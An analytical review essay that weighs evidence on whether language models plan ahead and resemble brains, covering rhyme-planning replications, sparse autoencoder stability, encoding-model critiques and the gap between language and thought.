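Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude. Several researchers have tried it on models with downloadable weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested the widest range of models, while Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter definition of planning to one family of models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked which token the rhyme depends on as the model writes the second line. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported a replication in two small models and later corrected the report. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

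| Study | Models | Where an intervention redirected the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Changed to suit the new ending |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line in all; line break strongly in two | Led towards the rhyme more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line, mainly in the 8B and 14B models | Changed, but suited the new rhyme no better |
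| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of first line in most; line break in one | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Final token before the rhyme | None left to write |

Maar and colleagues tested for planning in rhymes without using features. They averaged a model's internal activity over 85 lines that rhymed with, for example, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhymed with "sick", and added the slightly amplified difference to the activity at a single token. The second line then usually rhymed with "pain". To find out whether the second line's earlier words lead up to its rhyme, they removed its last word, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

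That conclusion is too strong for part of the evidence. The intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but the second line has to rhyme with that word. Changing how the model represents the word's sound may change which rhyme is required without changing any plan. The second line would also end differently in a model that used this word only when choosing the rhyme. The line break is a better test because it has no sound, and there the intervention had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

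Ma and Rui distinguished between the information a model holds at the line break and the information it uses there. They trained a simple classifier that could read the coming rhyme from the activity at that token in the largest models of all three families they tested (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). Then they copied activity from a prompt with a different rhyme into the same position. This redirected up to 63 per cent of the rhymes in Gemma 3 27B. It did almost nothing in the other models, even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because they kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

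The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and Gemma's rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, but Gemma differed from the other models by far more than that. Ma and Rui also traced the effect to five attention heads, which alone recovered nine-tenths of it. A classifier can evidently read the rhyme from a model's internal state even when the model doesn't use it, so a successful classifier is not evidence of planning.

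Jacopin had found an equally sharp effect in Gemma 2 2B. Injecting a feature for "around" at one token raised the probability of that word from about one in twenty million to 46 per cent, while the same injection at any other token did nothing. But that token was the last in the prompt, directly before the rhyming word, so there were no words in between for a plan to influence. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reported that the line break has no causal effect in either model and withdrew the claim to have found the same site as Anthropic.

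### Two definitions and a building

The researchers disagree partly because they define a plan differently. Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write earlier words that prepare for it. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation doesn't count as a plan.

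By this standard, their largest model, Qwen-3 14B, plans over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". Suppressing those features made it less likely to choose "an". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters often got the article wrong. The 4B and 8B versions did have the beginnings of the same mechanism, and amplifying the features improved their answers.

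The evidence for planning was weaker in couplets. When the researchers intervened, Qwen-3 14B adopted a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words before it changed. But when they removed the last word and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, it reached that rhyme about as often from the original line as from the altered one. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to a weak influence because it hides the first line, stops the intervention and requires only a result above chance. Both findings can be right if the earlier words make the rhyme slightly more likely without really setting it up. Hanna and Ameisen did find features that set up short phrases such as "in the night", and they found more of them in larger models. This favours Somers because it gives some reason to expect more planning as models grow, but planning several words ahead was rare in every model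 they studied.

Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, tested a different kind of planning. She gave language models a virtual walk-through of a building, then asked them about routes and shortcuts. In all but the simplest layouts, the models tended to fail or invent paths. "Do they really do planning?" she told Somers. "Not really." Newport had also written that a trained model doesn't plan.

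The rhyme experiments refute Newport's general statement but not Momennejad's objection. To find a shortcut, a model has to combine separate descriptions into one layout and compare routes that none of them includes. A couplet has one fixed goal and many acceptable ways to reach it, and Maar and colleagues concede that limited planning is enough to write one. They add that people also plan ahead when they speak, though their general planning is often poor.

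Her objection is also dated. She and her colleagues published these tests, called CogEval, in 2023, and the results don't show what the models of 2026 can do. Newer models can write out many intermediate steps before answering, which often improves the answer, as Anthropic noted when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet this ability. But a better score would still not show whether a model had built a map of the building, just as predicting orbits accurately did not show whether a model had learned a law of gravity.

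### Do the features belong to the model?

All the feature-based results depend on a trained tool, and a different tool might divide the activity differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Features also varied between runs in two other language models, though some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful breakdown of a model's activity but not a complete list of the parts it "truly" uses.

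They did not test the kind of replacement model that Anthropic built for Claude, but their result is a reason not to treat its 30 million features as an inventory of Claude's concepts. It casts less doubt on the intervention results. If swapping one group of features for another changes Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", Claude must have something that functions as an intermediate state, even if another tool would divide it up differently. The evidence for rhyme planning in Gemma 3 27B doesn't involve features, because both groups that found it worked directly on the model's activity.

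Anthropic has since developed another way of reading that activity, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026). It picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. It relies on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report these concepts when asked and call them up on request, but it is less able to report the rest of its processing. If the addition features belong to the rest, that would explain why Claude described them wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues compare the arrangement to conscious access in people but take no position on whether models have experiences, and Somers's argument doesn't require that they do.

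The new readings also depend on the method used to produce them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the text positions in the original average were noisy enough to corrupt it. Their improved version discards most of the poor readings, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses. They present this result as preliminary and informal.

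In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks more achievable. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, giving up what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called "ambitious reverse-engineering".

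Neither team abandoned the work because the models turned out to be simple. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason the team needs to look inside the models.

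## What comparisons with brains show

Features and circuits show what happens inside a model, but not whether anything similar happens in the brain. Somers relies on neuroscientists for that, and gives more space to their opinions than to their experiments. The opinions are also about different things. Evelina Fedorenko of M.I.T. and Kenneth Norman of Princeton value language models as research tools. Norman, who builds computer models of memory, can now give them the same material he gives people. Samuel Gershman of Harvard thinks the "stochastic parrot" label is outdated, but he bases this on what the systems can do rather than on comparisons with brains.

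Jonathan Cohen of Princeton comes closer to Somers's claim, telling him that "to a first approximation, your neocortex is your deep-learning mechanism." Somers adds that animals with large neocortices tend to be intelligent. That suggests the neocortex matters for intelligence, but it doesn't show that the neocortex learns the way a language model does.

### Faces as coordinates

Doris Tsao of Berkeley makes the strongest claim, that ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking". Her best-known experiments, published five years before ChatGPT's release, concern how monkeys see faces. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) reports recordings from 205 cells in two macaques, in patches of the visual cortex that respond strongly to faces.

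They started with photographs of 200 faces and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand to record the face's shape. They then warped each photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, which left only the differences that shape did not explain, called appearance. A standard statistical method found the 25 directions in which shape varied most and the 25 in which appearance varied most. Fifty numbers could then describe a face, and choosing 50 numbers at random produced a new one. The monkeys saw 2,000 faces made this way.

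Each cell turned out to respond to a face's position along a single direction in this space:

r = c·f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is the list of 50 numbers, c is the cell's list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. Suppose a cell gives one dimension a weight of 2, another a weight of −1, and the rest no weight. A face at (3, 1) and a face at (4, 3) both score 5, so the cell should respond equally to both, however different they look. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by constructing faces, during the recording, that differed only in ways that shouldn't affect a particular cell's response. The cells gave nearly the same response to all of them.

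The same equations work in reverse. The researchers used the activity of all 205 cells to estimate the 50 numbers and draw the face the monkey had seen. The estimate identified the right face from a set of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title, rejected the popular claim that this "cracked the code" of face recognition. They pointed out that neuroscientists had long proposed that many cells represent a face together, and that the rival idea of one cell per face was a straw man.

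Somers writes that Tsao's work built on research into how A.I. models represent faces. This is true only if "A.I. models" includes any method from computer vision. The 50 numbers came from the active appearance model, a technique from around 2000 that uses hand-placed landmarks and has no neural network in it. Chang and Tsao did try a neural network that they had trained to identify faces, and it fitted the cells worse. It explained 30 per cent of the variance in their responses, against 57 per cent for the hand-built model. (The comparison used a random sample of the network's units, so it may not show the network at its best.)

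Later work gives Somers better support. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues, including Tsao, used a network that learns by compressing each picture into a few numbers and rebuilding the picture from them. The network was not given any facial properties to look for, but it learned factors such as age and gender, and these matched single cells more closely than the active appearance model did. Learning by compression produced something like the brain's coordinates, which is the connection Somers draws between the two halves of his definition of understanding.

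The match has limits even within vision. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes faces and objects by their features in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. At first, a face cell responds along the same direction in this feature space for faces as for objects. About 100 milliseconds after a face appears, the direction changes. AlexNet processes an image in one forward sweep, so no fixed weighting of its features can describe both phases.

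Kanerva's model of memory did not explain where the addresses of memories come from, and the face cells show that a primate brain computes coordinates for at least one kind of thing. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) suggests that a related scheme extends beyond faces to visual cortex more generally. This makes it more plausible that positions in a space are a natural way to represent the world. But macaques have no language, and recognising a face is very different from working out which valve turns on a sprinkler. Tsao's remark about ChatGPT is an informed opinion that her recordings do not test.

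### Predicting a brain from a language model

The closest comparisons between brains and language models use encoding models, which are statistical fits that predict brain recordings from a network's internal activity. In one widely used dataset, ten people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. Researchers give the same passages to a language model and take its internal activity for each sentence. In GPT-2 XL, a large version of GPT-2, this activity is a vector of 1,600 numbers. For each small cube of brain tissue, the researchers fit 1,600 weights that predict the recorded response from this vector. One part of the dataset has only 384 sentences, few enough for 1,600 weights to fit almost anything, so the usual method penalises large weights. The researchers then predict the responses to held-out sentences and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

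Suppose the correlation is 0.3. Because recordings are noisy, no model could predict them perfectly, so researchers estimate a ceiling, for example by predicting one person's responses from everyone else's. If the ceiling is 0.6, the model has reached half of the attainable correlation. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the same result can also be correctly described as a quarter of the explainable variance (9 per cent out of a possible 36).

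In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best, and on one set it accounted for all the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and the researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. A year later Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues published recordings from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains, made while the patients listened to a podcast. They argued that brains, like models, predict the next word before it arrives and represent each word according to its context. In 2025 they extended the method to everyday conversation.

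Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets from 2021 and found that most of the main results did not hold up. The original study chose its test sentences at random, so the second sentence of a passage might be in the test set while the first and third were in the training data. Brain responses close together in time resemble one another, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used only information about which sentences or words were neighbours, and it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL did, or better.

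When they held out whole passages instead, this baseline scored zero, as its design guaranteed, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. They then tried another baseline, based on the position of each sentence or word and the number of words. For the passages, they added static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context. The last two columns show how much of GPT-2 XL's success each baseline accounts for.

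| Recordings | People | Neighbours only, random test items | Simple features, whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages (scanner) | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Reading sentences (electrodes) | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Listening to stories (scanner) | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With the stricter test, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer matched the brain better, except when the comparison included static word vectors. Position and word count also accounted for more than 98 per cent of the brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. On these data, that removes most of the reason to think that the Transformer design is brain-like before training.

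This does not show that the brain ignores meaning. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence, so a word's position may partly reflect how much the reader has understood. Large models also overfit small datasets more easily, which puts GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage.

A collaborator of Hasson's, reviewing an earlier version in *Open reviews* (2025), accepted the criticism but warned against throwing "the baby out with the bathwater". The reviewer noted that Goldstein and Hasson's studies had used continuous stretches of data for testing, and that research with about 100 people had found the link between next-word prediction and brain fit that did not hold here. Hadidi and colleagues largely agree. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one chose its test items at random. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates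 of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, also found that correlations between models and brains survived several other checks. The criticism therefore doesn't discredit the whole field, but it still undermines the 2021 claim, which had made the strongest case that models resemble brains.

Even a sound encoding model provides less evidence than Somers needs. It shows that brain responses can be calculated from information in a network, but two systems can contain the same information and use it differently. Good language modelling also doesn't require a good match with the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling language well.

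### Language is not the same as thought

Fedorenko's own research points to a more serious limit on these comparisons. The human language network, a set of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to these regions lose much of their language but can still do mathematics, reason, and work out what others are thinking. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which Fedorenko co-wrote, therefore separates formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to deal with the world. Most encoding studies by Fedorenko and her colleagues measure the language network. Even a perfect match with that network would show that a model processes sentences as people do, but not whether it thinks.

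AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tracked the two kinds of competence as models learned. They tested eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens, and held out whole topics or stories. The match with the language network rose sharply after about 128 million tokens, peaked at around 8 billion, and then levelled off. Grammar skill levelled off at about the same point. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the match had levelled off.

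Language models "outgrow" the human language network, in the words of the paper's subtitle, through longer training rather than greater size. When the researchers compared equal numbers of units, a model's size did not reliably predict how well it matched that network. Models that became better than people at guessing the next word also became worse at predicting which words slow human readers down.

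This result weakens the argument that better models are more like brains, but it isn't evidence against thinking in models. If people reason mostly outside the language network, a model that learns to reason should acquire abilities that the language network does not have. The best way to address Fedorenko's problem is therefore to look in models for counterparts of the brain's other regions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 18 models sentences and strings of non-words, and picked out the units that responded more to sentences. Switching off these units severely damaged the models' language, while switching off random units did not. With other tests, they found units in only some of the models that behaved like the brain networks for demanding reasoning and for understanding other minds.

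*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) extends the comparison between models and brains to creativity, and *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) matches specialised models with particular brain systems. These comparisons are the right kind of evidence for Somers's case, but they have to pass the same checks that the 2021 results failed.

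Fedorenko and her colleagues have also compared the behaviour of models and people, reporting in 2025 that the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning predicts how long people take on the same problem, across seven kinds of task. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues varied the length of one open model's reasoning and sometimes removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.

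The addition result is more damaging than the finding of unnecessary reasoning. People also sometimes keep thinking after they have found the answer, so that finding does not prove that a model's effort is unrelated to difficulty. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model copies the length of the worked solutions in its training data, which are longer for harder problems. That would produce the correlation even if models and people do not reason alike.

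### What the models lack

Somers himself names several differences between models and people. The largest is the amount of text they need, though his figure of a few million words for a child is too low. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year. At that rate, a five-year-old would have heard roughly 10 to 35 million.

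The correction barely changes the gap, because DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens are still at least 400,000 times the five-year-old's total. But the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked had learned most of their grammar after about 4 billion tokens, a little over a hundred times the upper figure for the five-year-old. Most of the remaining trillions evidently go towards knowledge and skills that no five-year-old has. Learning efficiency is still the clearest difference between children and models, but it concerns how understanding is acquired and doesn't settle whether a trained model has any.

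Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told Somers that "we're not training the systems in the right way" if the aim is a humanlike mind. Somers's example is that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A chatbot "remembers" a user by keeping written notes and rereading them, whereas a human brain changes continuously and may replay the day's events to the neocortex during sleep. In 2026 weights are still usually fixed, and companies mostly update a model by releasing a new one. This limits what a model can learn from experience, but it is a weak objection to the claim that models understand. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords.

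Tsao's own reservation is more relevant to the argument. She thinks language models work because "they're piggybacking on language", which Somers compares to experience that someone has already chewed. People have sorted the world into objects, causes and intentions before they write about it, so a model that compresses their text starts with many of those distinctions already made. Relying on other people's discoveries doesn't rule out understanding, since a student can come to understand gravity from a textbook. But if Tsao is right, the success of language models is weaker evidence that prediction alone can extract understanding from raw experience, as Somers supposes a baby's neocortex does.

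Gershman asked why there had been no comparable revolution in reasoning about video, and said that vision models struggled with common-sense physics. Somers's examples, from a DeepMind video generator, are a glass that bounces instead of shattering and ropes that merge into a knot. These examples date from 2025 and are poor evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026. Brain recordings suggest a similar weakness in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2025) identifies physical common sense, along with social and emotional understanding, as the main themes in the brain responses that language models failed to predict. GPT-2 XL predicted the responses better after extra training on those subjects. This suggests that the model had not learned enough about them, rather than that they cannot be learned from text, although the recordings covered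 only people following stories.

Of the people Somers quotes, Hasson is the most convinced. He said of neural networks, "I really think it could be the right model for cognition," and he worries less that the models resemble people than that people resemble the models. His own experiments are good evidence for this view of how people follow speech. But cognition also includes abilities that Fedorenko's work separates from language, and for those the comparisons between models and brains are newer and fewer. Norman, who works at the same university, worries that people have gone from deep scepticism to "totally dropping their shields". The history of the 2021 study supports his concern, because a baseline with no language in it was enough to match the study's best model.
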